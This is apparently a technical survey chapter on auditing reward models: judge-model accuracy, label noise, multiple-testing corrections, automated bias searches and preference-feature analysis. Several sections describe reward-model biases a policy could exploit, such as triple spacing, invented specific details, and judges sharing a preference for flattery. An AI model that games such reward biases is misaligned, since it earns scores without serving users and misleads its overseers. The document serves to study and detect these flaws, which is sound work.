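Judge models can compare any two answers cheaply, but their accuracy too varies by topic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, but 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety. Some of that drop may come from disputed labels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

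Asking several judges helps less than one would hope. The correlation between the errors of these three was 0.56 on the first dataset and 0.60 on the second. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ between n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On RewardBench 2, all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three strong judges alone was still more accurate on that benchmark. If all the judges are wrong about one kind of answer and the reward model is right, the reward model will appear to have a failure slice.

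How judges compare with people also depends on the rating scale and the reference used. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judge models with three human raters on questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales. The judges seemed better than people on task quality when they were compared with the average of the three raters and the raters only with each other, but this advantage vanished when both comparisons used the same kind of reference. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same on three other benchmarks, where people did better overall once the references matched.

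### Categories chosen in advance

Most audits of reward models report accuracy on a list of categories, which are slices that somebody named before looking at the errors, and don't try to discover new ones. RewardBench 2 has six such categories, and the last column shows the scores of the Skywork model that led the benchmark when Malik and colleagues published it.

| Category | Prompts | How the right answer is fixed | Leader's score |
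|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program, plus manual checks | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority voting, plus manual checks | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, plus manual checks | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers written to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checks | 81.2 |

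The categories mix the kinds of slice described above. Maths is defined by the kind of prompt. Focus is defined by how its wrong answers were produced, which was by having a language model respond to a slightly different request. Ties depends on relations among the answers. A question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers, and a reward model scores higher for ranking all of them above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

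Each category has its own reference, so a gap between two categories may partly come from the references. The categories are also small. In a category of 160 prompts, a score of 66.3 has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and splitting the category by type of instruction would leave only a few prompts per type. Outside Ties, these scores are lower than accuracy on separate pairs would be, because each prompt is a four-way choice.

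A named category can contain unintended shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for them in RewardBench 2. They had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false, and tested which patterns were associated with right or wrong answers. In the Focus category, nine of the top ten patterns concerned length, formatting or other structure. In Safety, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal. For precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived testing.

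Ravuru and Srivastava ran no reward model on these data, so their patterns show properties of the benchmark rather than failures of a model. Still, Skywork's two highest scores are in Focus and Safety, and its lowest is in precise instruction following, where no pattern survived. Six categories are too few to establish a link, but a reward model could get some of its high scores from such patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that precise instruction following may contain no surface cues, or may contain cues that a short program cannot express.

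### Disputed topics look like failures

Wrong labels lower a reward model's measured accuracy even where the model is right. Let a be the share of pairs on which the model is right and e the share on which the label is wrong. Model and label agree if both are right or both are wrong, because there are only two answers to choose from. If their errors are independent,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

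If a model is right 90% of the time and the labels are wrong 25% of the time, this gives 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. The last column shows how often two annotators with that error rate would agree.

| Labels wrong | Measured accuracy | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 25% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 58% | 52% |

The model is equally good in every row. But if most of a dataset has clean labels and one topic has 40% wrong labels, a slice discovery method will find a coherent group of prompts with accuracy 32 points below the rest. It will return that topic as a failure slice, and may well describe it accurately. Political questions and matters of taste are likely examples. On some of these, people sincerely disagree, and neither label is wrong. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, a model that always picks the majority's answer will match a random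 person's label 60% of the time, and no model can do better.

Judge models can produce the same illusion. Suppose a judge is right 92% of the time on one topic and 71% on another, as in the averages from Hossain and colleagues. A reward model that is right 90% of the time on both topics would appear to score 84% and 67%. The judge's errors would cause the entire 17-point gap.

The formula fails when model errors and label errors are not independent, which is often the case. A reward model trained on the same annotators' choices may have learned their mistakes. If the model is wrong on 10% of pairs and the labels are wrong on 25%, measured accuracy is 65% when the errors never coincide and 85% when every model error is also a label error. In the second case, every pair the model gets wrong counts as correct, so the labels would not reveal a real failure slice.

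An auditor who knows e can solve the formula for a:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 58% measured accuracy and a label error rate of e = 0.40, the corrected accuracy is 90%. This estimate is sensitive to e because the correction divides by 1 − 2e, which is only 0.2 here. If e is actually 0.35, the corrected accuracy is 77%, and if e is 0.25, it is 66%. Even if e is known to be exactly 0.40, the corrected accuracy for a slice of 200 pairs has a standard error of about 17 points.

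A more robust check is to have a second person label the pairs in a suspicious slice. If the two labels agree on only 52% of the pairs, a reward model that matches 58% of the original labels is doing no worse than a person would. If they agree on 95%, label noise can't explain a score of 58%, and the slice is worth investigating.

### A hundred candidate slices

Small slices vary a lot by chance. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs overall, and one slice has 24 correct out of 40, or 60%. If the model's true accuracy on the slice were also 80%, the exact binomial probability of 24 or fewer correct would be

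P(X ≤ 24) = Σ C(40, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 24, ≈ 0.0029

This is about 1 in 340. If someone had picked this one slice before seeing the results, it would be strong evidence of a failure.

A method that proposes 100 slices has 100 chances to find one with low accuracy by luck. If the true accuracy were 80% on all of them and they didn't overlap, at least one would do this badly about 25% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so each slice needs a probability below 0.0005. The slice with 24 correct out of 40 doesn't meet this threshold; it would need 22 or fewer correct. A slice with 48 correct out of 80 has the same accuracy of 60%, but its probability is about 0.00003, well below the threshold.

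Bonferroni is strict, especially when slices overlap and tend to fail together. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. It ranks the probabilities and compares the smallest with 0.0005, the next with 0.001, and so on. The slice with 24 correct would pass if at least five other slices had smaller probabilities, because the sixth threshold is 0.003. They also require each pattern to pass again on held-out data.

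Earlier work on text guarded less strictly against chance findings. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* reports a test at the 5% level for each of its 26 slices and does not mention correcting for multiple tests. At that level, about one of the 26 slices would appear to differ from its dataset by chance even if none really did. Hua and colleagues called a feature significant for a slice if its probability was below 0.05, so a slice checked against all 38 features on their list could easily show one or two significant features by chance.

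Even a corrected test overstates the significance of slices from methods such as Domino and Edisa, which use the errors to form the slices. Correcting for 100 proposals doesn't account for the other groupings the algorithm could have returned. Testing on fresh pairs avoids this problem. If an auditor shortlists five slices and collects new pairs for each, the significance threshold is 0.01, and 24 correct out of 40 is enough to meet it.

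The new pairs also need to be independent. If the 40 pairs come from ten prompts with four pairs each, and errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 21 independent pairs under the formula from Hossain and colleagues. Sampling more prompts helps more than sampling more answers to the same prompts.

More data will not remove a false finding caused by noisy labels. If the reward model is right 90% of the time on a disputed topic but 40% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 58%, and 400 new pairs would show about the same. The difference from an average of 80% would still be statistically significant after any of these corrections.

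## Searching for reward model biases in words

Slice discovery starts from existing pairs of answers and then looks for a description. An auditor can instead write the description first, make pairs of answers that differ in the described feature, and check whether the reward model's scores change. The auditor can then make as many new pairs as the statistical analysis requires, and never has to describe an unnamed cluster. But this method can find only failures that a person or a language model has thought to put into words.

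In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues automate the whole search by having language models propose descriptions of possible biases, test them and revise the promising ones. The method needs only the reward model's scores, so an outside auditor could run it without the model's weights or training data.

### Two measurements for each attribute

The method measures every attribute A on counterfactual pairs in two ways. R(A), the average score difference introduced earlier, gives the bias strength. For the judge win rate, J(A), a judge model compares the two versions in each pair:

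J(A) = average of j, where j is 1 if the judge picks the version with A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise

If the judge picks the version with A in 10 of 100 pairs and calls 12 a tie, J(A) is 0.16. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Wang and colleagues chose as an affordable stand-in for people.

R(A) averages the sizes of the changes, while J(A) only counts wins. A few large increases can therefore make R(A) positive even if most of the scores fall. For example, if adding an attribute lowers the score by 0.1 in nine pairs and raises it by 5 in the tenth, R(A) is +0.41.

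### How the search runs

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as requests to confirm a conspiracy theory or to draft a workplace email. For each topic, one language model generated concrete situations and another generated prompts that people might send in those situations. The search runs separately for each topic because a reward model may reward an attribute on only one topic.

Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters then answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them, so the answers the reward model rated highest appear to be worst. They then ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, which encourages the language model to name flaws. They don't mention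 reward model biases, because that might lead the model to repeat well-known ones from its training data. After merging proposals that mean the same thing, they keep 64.

Each round of testing uses 16 prompts in the first round and 32 after that. GPT-5 mini edits the sampled answers to add the attribute and is instructed to change nothing else. The reward model and the judge then compare the edited answers with the originals.

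Selection has to balance a high R(A) against a low J(A). The algorithm first drops up to 40% of the attributes, starting with the lowest R(A), and then up to 30%, starting with the highest J(A). Among the rest, it prefers attributes for which no other attribute has both a higher R(A) and a lower J(A). For example, an attribute with R = 2.0 and J = 0.40 and one with R = 0.5 and J = 0.05 can both survive, but one with R = 0.4 and J = 0.30 is worse than the second on both measures.

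A language model then writes four variations of each of the 16 remaining attributes, and the originals stay in the pool. The search tests 320 attributes per topic over five rounds, and the best ten go on to validation, which uses held-out prompts and adds two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Attributes have to meet both criteria at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which typically leaves zero to five per topic. Finally, Wang and colleagues remove duplicates and keep only the attributes that people would consider undesirable.

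They also tested whether repeated rounds helped. With the same total of 320 attributes, five rounds gave better results than three, and three gave better results than testing all 320 at once. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

### Results on a leading reward model

The reward model tested was Skywork-V2-8B, the leader of RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of these candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a further set of unseen prompts. The table shows six of them, plus "Hope this helps!", which is not one of the 10. The ranges cover the three rewriters.

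| Topic | Attribute added to the answer | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 |
| Invented events | Quotes a named official without a citation | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| The model's consciousness | Explains technical terms in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
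| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| Python debugging | Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.88 to +0.96 | 0.50 |

Some of these biases are plainly bad. When a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert, the original answer refuses. The edited answer also refuses, but adds that people get caught because they act nervous or carry the wrong identification. The suggestion to see a mental health professional is more debatable. In one example, a user insists that aircraft trails are chemicals meant for population control, and the edited answer adds this suggestion to the original "I can't help with that." The judge usually prefers answers without the extra sentence, but a clinician might disagree.

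The criterion doesn't count the reward model's preference for "Hope this helps!" as a bias, because the judge treats the phrase as irrelevant, which makes J(A) exactly 0.50. Yet the phrase adds about 0.9 to the score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that turns an even choice between two answers into a predicted 71% preference for the one with the phrase.

The evidence for the 10 biases is also uneven. Wang and colleagues required significance with at least two of the three rewriters, but they applied this rule separately to the reward model and the judge, so the two results did not have to come from the same pair of rewriters. For example, with Claude Haiku's edits, the reward model favoured advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory, but the judge slightly favoured it too. With Grok's edits, the judge disliked the advice, but the reward model's score fell a little. Only GPT-5 mini's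 edits met both conditions. The same is true of the bias towards mentioning the mistakes that get people caught. Seven of the 10 biases, including those towards triple spacing and the unsourced quotation, hold with all three rewriters.

### From a typo to triple spacing

Wang and colleagues found triple spacing the most surprising result. It began with a single sampled answer that happened to contain a typo, which led the language model to propose spelling mistakes as an attribute.

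| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small spelling mistakes or typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spacing | +0.41 | 0.03 |

Both early attributes did badly with the reward model, so a search for high rewards alone would probably have dropped them. They seem to have survived because they did even worse with the judge. The judge rejected doubled words every time, giving them a J(A) of zero, the lowest possible value, so only another attribute with a J(A) of zero could beat them. Keeping such candidates let the search move from spelling to spacing, where the reward model does have a bias.

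Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics.

| Topic | R(A) for triple spacing |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 |
| Interpreting a dream | −0.67 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 |

The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on seven and close to zero on two. It averaged only +0.07 over the 20 topics, so a search that pooled all the prompts would almost certainly have missed it. Wang and colleagues say that the bias tends to appear on conversational prompts that ask for plain text. That fits the topics at the top of the table, but the reward model penalises the extra spaces in explanations of science and dreams, which are also plain text. Nobody has described the prompts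 on which the edit works as exactly as "triple spaces between words" describes the edit itself.

### A true description that is too narrow

One topic consisted of questions about events that sound plausible but never happened. Here the search found that the reward model favours quotations attributed to a named official or agency. For example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected one of its polls. The original answer says it can't provide that information, and the edited answer adds that the editor-in-chief, a "Jane Doe", called the claim false.

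Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one example of a wider bias. Before looking at the test results, they wrote a broader attribute by hand: specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Its bias strength was 2.52, about twice that of the quotation, and its judge win rate was 0.156. They speculate that rewards like this may be one reason language models learn to sound more convincing during training.

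Although the narrow finding was correct, a developer who relied on it might train the reward model to penalise unsourced quotations but not invented dates and places. The search selects descriptions that score well, and nothing in it favours the most general one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reading the pairs behind each finding, where a person could notice the wider pattern.

### Attributes that nobody proposes

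The 17 candidates give little information about what the search missed. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues injected biases of their own and checked whether the language model would propose them. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used the same reward model as both the reward model and the judge. For answers with the attribute, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

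The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Scores that noisy contain little information about the attribute, so the language model was probably listing features it noticed in the answers, whether or not they explained the scores.

How often the attribute appeared in the samples mattered much more. The language model did best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it. If every answer has the attribute, or none does, the language model has nothing to compare. If 1% of answers have an attribute and the language model sees eight answers at a time, only about 8% of these groups will contain an example. Each success rate comes from ten attempts, so the exact shape of the relationship between frequency and success is uncertain.

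Mutation can partly make up for this. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spacing and "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers. But mutation reached triple spacing only through a lucky typo, and there may be no similar path to another bias. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That seems fair for biases like the injected ones, which are common features with familiar names, but the test didn't include any attribute that takes a long or unusual phrase to describe.

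### Attributes fixed in advance

Earlier work avoided the proposal step by writing the list of attributes beforehand. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity, neutrality and verbosity. They start from a pair of answers that the reward model has ranked. GPT-4o finds the words relevant to one attribute and edits around them, to make the winning answer worse or the losing answer better. An edit that reverses the reward model's choice suggests that the attribute mattered, and the share of pairs in which this happens is the attribute's preference flip rate.

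Flip rates depend on how far apart the two answers' scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers the winner's score by 2 points reverses the choice if it led by 1.5 but not if it led by 3, whereas R(A) would count the drop in both cases. Flips are still useful for explaining a single decision. In one example, a user asks who owns a phone number, and two small reward models both score the answer that protects the owner's privacy higher. Making that answer less assertive or less relevant was enough to reverse the first model's choice. The second model's choice reversed only when the edit made the answer less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice, which its accuracy on the original pair could not have revealed.

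The method also showed, surprisingly, that one reward model correctly favoured a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights but scored the refusal even higher when it was edited to be disrespectful to the user. However, a list of 15 general qualities is unlikely to help anyone find a bias as specific as one involving triple spacing.

### A trained explainer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write the descriptions. This explainer reads a prompt and two answers that the reward model has ranked, and lists specific behaviours that might account for the ranking, such as restating the question before answering. The method tests each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. The explainer then trains on the results, with descriptions that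 pass both tests as good examples and the others as bad ones. After training, it can explain a new pair without any edits to the answers.

They evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. For each reward model, the table shows how often descriptions from the best of three explainers passed both tests.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
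| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Training helps, but more than half of the descriptions still fail. If an edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, and the two tests were independent, a quarter of descriptions would pass both by chance.

In one of the successes, RM-Mistral-7B used a shortcut, rewarding the look of a worked solution when both answers were wrong. The prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which gives v = −1. The lower-scoring answer was just v = 4, while the higher-scoring answer worked through steps to reach v = 24. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding one to the other answer raised its score by 1.3.

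To find biases, He and colleagues look at pairs of answers that the reward model and people rank differently, and keep the descriptions that pass both tests. For RM-Mistral-7B, they found six biases, including padding, overly polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Using human preferences avoids the need for a judge model, but it can identify the wrong behaviour as a bias. If people preferred one answer because it was correct, a clear layout in the other answer could still pass both tests. The sample was also only 50 pairs. If the model and people ranked a quarter of them differently, the six biases would come from about a dozen pairs.

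The descriptions did help with repairs. He and colleagues added the biases to losing answers and trained RM-Mistral-7B to keep ranking those answers lower. Its score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the descriptions account for perhaps 2.5 of the 8.5 points. They account for most of the gain on JudgeBiasBench, a similar test, where the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with the biased answers and to 70.1 with ordinary data.

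### Edits that change more than one thing

All these methods assume that an edit changes only the attribute under test. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how badly this assumption can fail. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much beginning with a vowel affects a reward model's scores. It should have no effect. But GPT-4o, which rewrote the reviews for this test, also corrected the typos without being asked.

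In one example, the original review began with a vowel and scored −7.6. The version rewritten to begin with a consonant scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that an opening vowel costs 2 points, when the difference really comes from the typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice. They have GPT-4o turn the rewritten review back into one that begins with a vowel, and compare the two rewrites:

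effect of A = R(rewrite of the rewrite, with A) − R(rewrite, without A)

Both versions now have corrected spelling and score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero regardless of the number of typos added, while the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as typos increased.

The correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the attribute, and if they affect the score independently of the attribute. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition. The change in length from adding a quotation doesn't, because removing the quotation makes the answer shorter instead of longer. A second rewrite therefore can't separate the effect of the quotation from the effect of length.

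Wang and colleagues mostly use a single rewrite. To save money, they treat the sampled answer as the version without the attribute, which exposes them to the problem Reber and colleagues describe. Their main protections are telling the rewriter to leave existing mistakes alone and using three rewriters from different companies. They also had GPT-5 mini grade the edits, and most got 9 or 10 out of 10. However, the score changes from Claude Haiku's and Grok's edits correlated at only 0.51, so evidently two rewriters can add the same attribute to the same answer and change its score by quite different amounts.

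The search may also favour the quirks of one rewriter, because GPT-5 mini made all the edits during the five rounds. On the test set, its edits produced the largest reward gain of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates. The most extreme case was the use of long bullet points instead of punchy lines in TikTok ideas. GPT-5 mini's edits raised the score by 6.37, Claude Haiku's by 0.27 and Grok's by 0.99. The requirement that two rewriters agree excluded this attribute.

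High grades for an edit don't guarantee a clean comparison either. He and colleagues had two models grade their edits, and the average grades were above 9 out of 10. One of the edits they present is meant to make a response answer the question directly before giving context. The question is why cattle can fly, and the original answer is muddled and mentions cattle that "have wings or the ability to fly". The edit puts "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of it, and the score rises from 0.3 to 3.0. This makes the answer more direct, but it also adds a clear and correct statement that the original lacked.

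### Invented prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts because they struggled to extract coherent topics from records of real conversations. They acknowledge that real users may ask different things. The search can therefore show that a bias exists on some prompts, but not how often it would affect real use.

A bias may also have no effect on training, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a language model writes. None of the sampled answers had triple spacing, for example. Language models already invent details, so that is a more immediate concern.

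### A judge with the same bias

If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard the attribute. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and well aligned, and they publish sample pairs so that readers can check the findings. But readers can only catch false alarms this way, because the findings leave out any bias that the judge shares.

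Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, provide evidence that this happens. They tested five attributes chosen in advance, using double rewrites and the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs per attribute. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. With a J(A) of 0.8, flattery would never count as a bias, however strongly the reward model favoured it. All three judges are older than the one Wang and colleagues used, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

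When answers can be checked, no judge is needed to decide which is better. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) use a similar cycle of proposals and tests to find biases in judge models. A language model adds a suspected bias to the wrong answers in a benchmark that has objectively correct answers, and the bias counts if the judge then makes more mistakes. They found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and the error rate rose by an average of 6.9 points. However, any increase in errors counted, no matter how small. The model with 48 biases was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, barely better than chance, so some of its biases are probably noise.

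Tone and tact can't be checked against an answer key, so an auditor needs people to assess them. The search already measures R(A) before it uses the judge, so the auditor can easily list the attributes that the reward model favours most, including those that the judge also favours. Asking people to vote on 100 pairs for each of the top few attributes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would catch some of the biases that the judge shares with the reward model.

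## How much of a preference dataset named features explain

A search for biases produces a list of attributes, but the list doesn't show how much of people's choices those attributes explain. Measuring that requires tracking information through four steps: a network turns each text into an embedding, a second network reduces the embedding to a few features, a language model names the features, and a reader applies the names to new texts. Information can be lost at any step, and the studies below measure the loss at different steps.

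### From two answers to a list of preferences

Movva and colleagues studied seven preference datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments compared by upvotes, and LMArena, where website visitors vote between chatbots.

Each dataset has its own sparse autoencoder of the kind described earlier, which uses 32 features to represent the difference between two answers' embeddings. Unlike in most sparse autoencoders, the feature values can be negative. A feature for emojis is positive if the first answer has more of them and negative if the second does, so swapping the answers only flips the sign. When the values could only be positive, the network tended to learn each concept twice, once for each direction.

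A language model writes five candidate names for each feature from different samples of pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the name whose verdicts on other pairs correlate best with the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how the feature relates to people's choices:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from looking important just because it occurs in longer answers. They use this formula to calculate how much the predicted win rate changes when an answer has the feature and its rival doesn't, at equal length.

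| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs where it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48% | 16% |
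| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

The sustainability result shows how an accurate name can mislead. Annotators seem to have rejected answers for bringing up the environment unprompted, when users had asked for help with a formal outfit or a first website. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or left. The features come from the answers alone, so they can't show whether a subject was relevant to the prompt. A reward model trained on these choices might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

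On LMArena, people often voted for a harmful answer over a correct refusal, and a reward model trained on those votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model, which raised the score to 46.2% with no significant loss elsewhere. Because they selected the pairs by the feature's values, the experiment doesn't show that someone with only the feature's name could have found them.

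### From text to features

To see how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues used them to predict people's choices and compared the result with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They measured both by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the same measure as in the chest X-ray study. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the reward model's signal that the features recover is

(AUC of the features − 0.5) / (AUC of the reward model − 0.5)

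For LMArena, that is 0.200 / 0.216, or 93%. The table also gives the share for a predictor that uses the full embedding difference, before the autoencoder reduces it to features.

| Dataset | AUC, reward model | AUC, features | Share recovered by full embedding | Share recovered by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 98% | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 78% | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 78% | 70% |
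| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 81% | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 51% | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 77% | 67% |

On average, the embedding loses 23% of the signal and the reduction to features loses another 10%. On PRISM, almost all of the loss comes from the embedding, so a better set of features would hardly help. On HH-RLHF, both steps lose a lot. Part of the reason is that the embedding covers only the answers. When Movva and colleagues let the predictor use interactions between prompt and answer, the embedding's AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which raised its share of the signal from 51% to 60%.

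With 128 features instead of 32, the number of distinct features with acceptable names on Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72, but the average AUC across the datasets did not rise. An auditor would have three times as many findings to read but would not predict people's choices any better.

These percentages probably overstate how well the method works. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The features would presumably recover less on those questions. The percentages also depend on the reward model used for comparison. The features look best on LMArena partly because the reward model does worst there, and a better reward model would lower the 93% even if the features stayed the same.

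### From features to names

The regression behind the 67% average uses the features' numerical values, not their names. It seems to include all 32 features, even those whose names failed the check. The published lists for the seven datasets contain 16 to 31 named features each, with an average of about 23. A separate comparison in the same paper gives an average of 19.6.

In that comparison, the average correlation between a name's verdicts and its feature's values was 0.33. Squaring this gives 0.11, so a typical name accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in its feature. This understates the names' accuracy a little, because the verdicts can only be −1, 0 or 1 while the features vary continuously, so even a perfect name would have a correlation below 1. But with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a name needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to be kept, which corresponds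 to 3% of the variation.

A name that describes its feature poorly can lose most of the feature's power to predict people's choices. Suppose the feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the choices, and verdicts based on the name have a correlation of 0.33 with the feature. If the errors in the verdicts are unrelated to the choices, the correlation between verdicts and choices is 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.1. But the errors may be related to the choices. The verdicts could even predict choices better than the feature does, if people care about the named concept and the feature detects it only roughly.

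There is some evidence that the names describe things people care about. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and a judge model found that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Random features matched that often because broad names fit many explanations. The judge also ignored direction, so "I liked the list" would match a feature about avoiding lists. Three outside researchers rated the names of 47 of the most predictive features as interpretable, but an interpretable name can still describe its feature inaccurately.

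### Principles for another model to follow

A more direct test of a description is to give it to a reader and see whether the reader can reproduce people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this with a language model as the reader. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by them. The inverse method infers the principles from the judgements.

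The method shows a language model one preference pair at a time and asks for rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. For each training pair, a language model then uses each rule to vote for one answer or marks the rule as irrelevant. The method ranks the rules by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top five. It also drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, so the list can't include a pattern confined to a narrow slice, however reliable it is.

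In the final test, a judge model is given the principles or works without them, and chooses between answers. The table shows how often its choices match the labels. GPT-4o was the judge in the first two rows and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo in the third.

| Data | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, people's choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, every choice reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
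| Invented preferences, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |

The first row is weak evidence about the principles, because GPT-4o already shares many of people's preferences and can use them wherever the principles are vague. The principles made it slightly worse, perhaps because it followed a short list where it would otherwise have judged more subtly.

When the labels are reversed, GPT-4o's own preferences no longer help it match them, and the principles raise agreement by almost 40 points, to 66.4%. Always choosing the opposite of GPT-4o's unaided verdict would give 72.3% agreement. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can push GPT-4o into an "opposite persona" that reverses its preferences even on matters the principles don't mention. If so, the 66.4% overstates how much information the principles contain.

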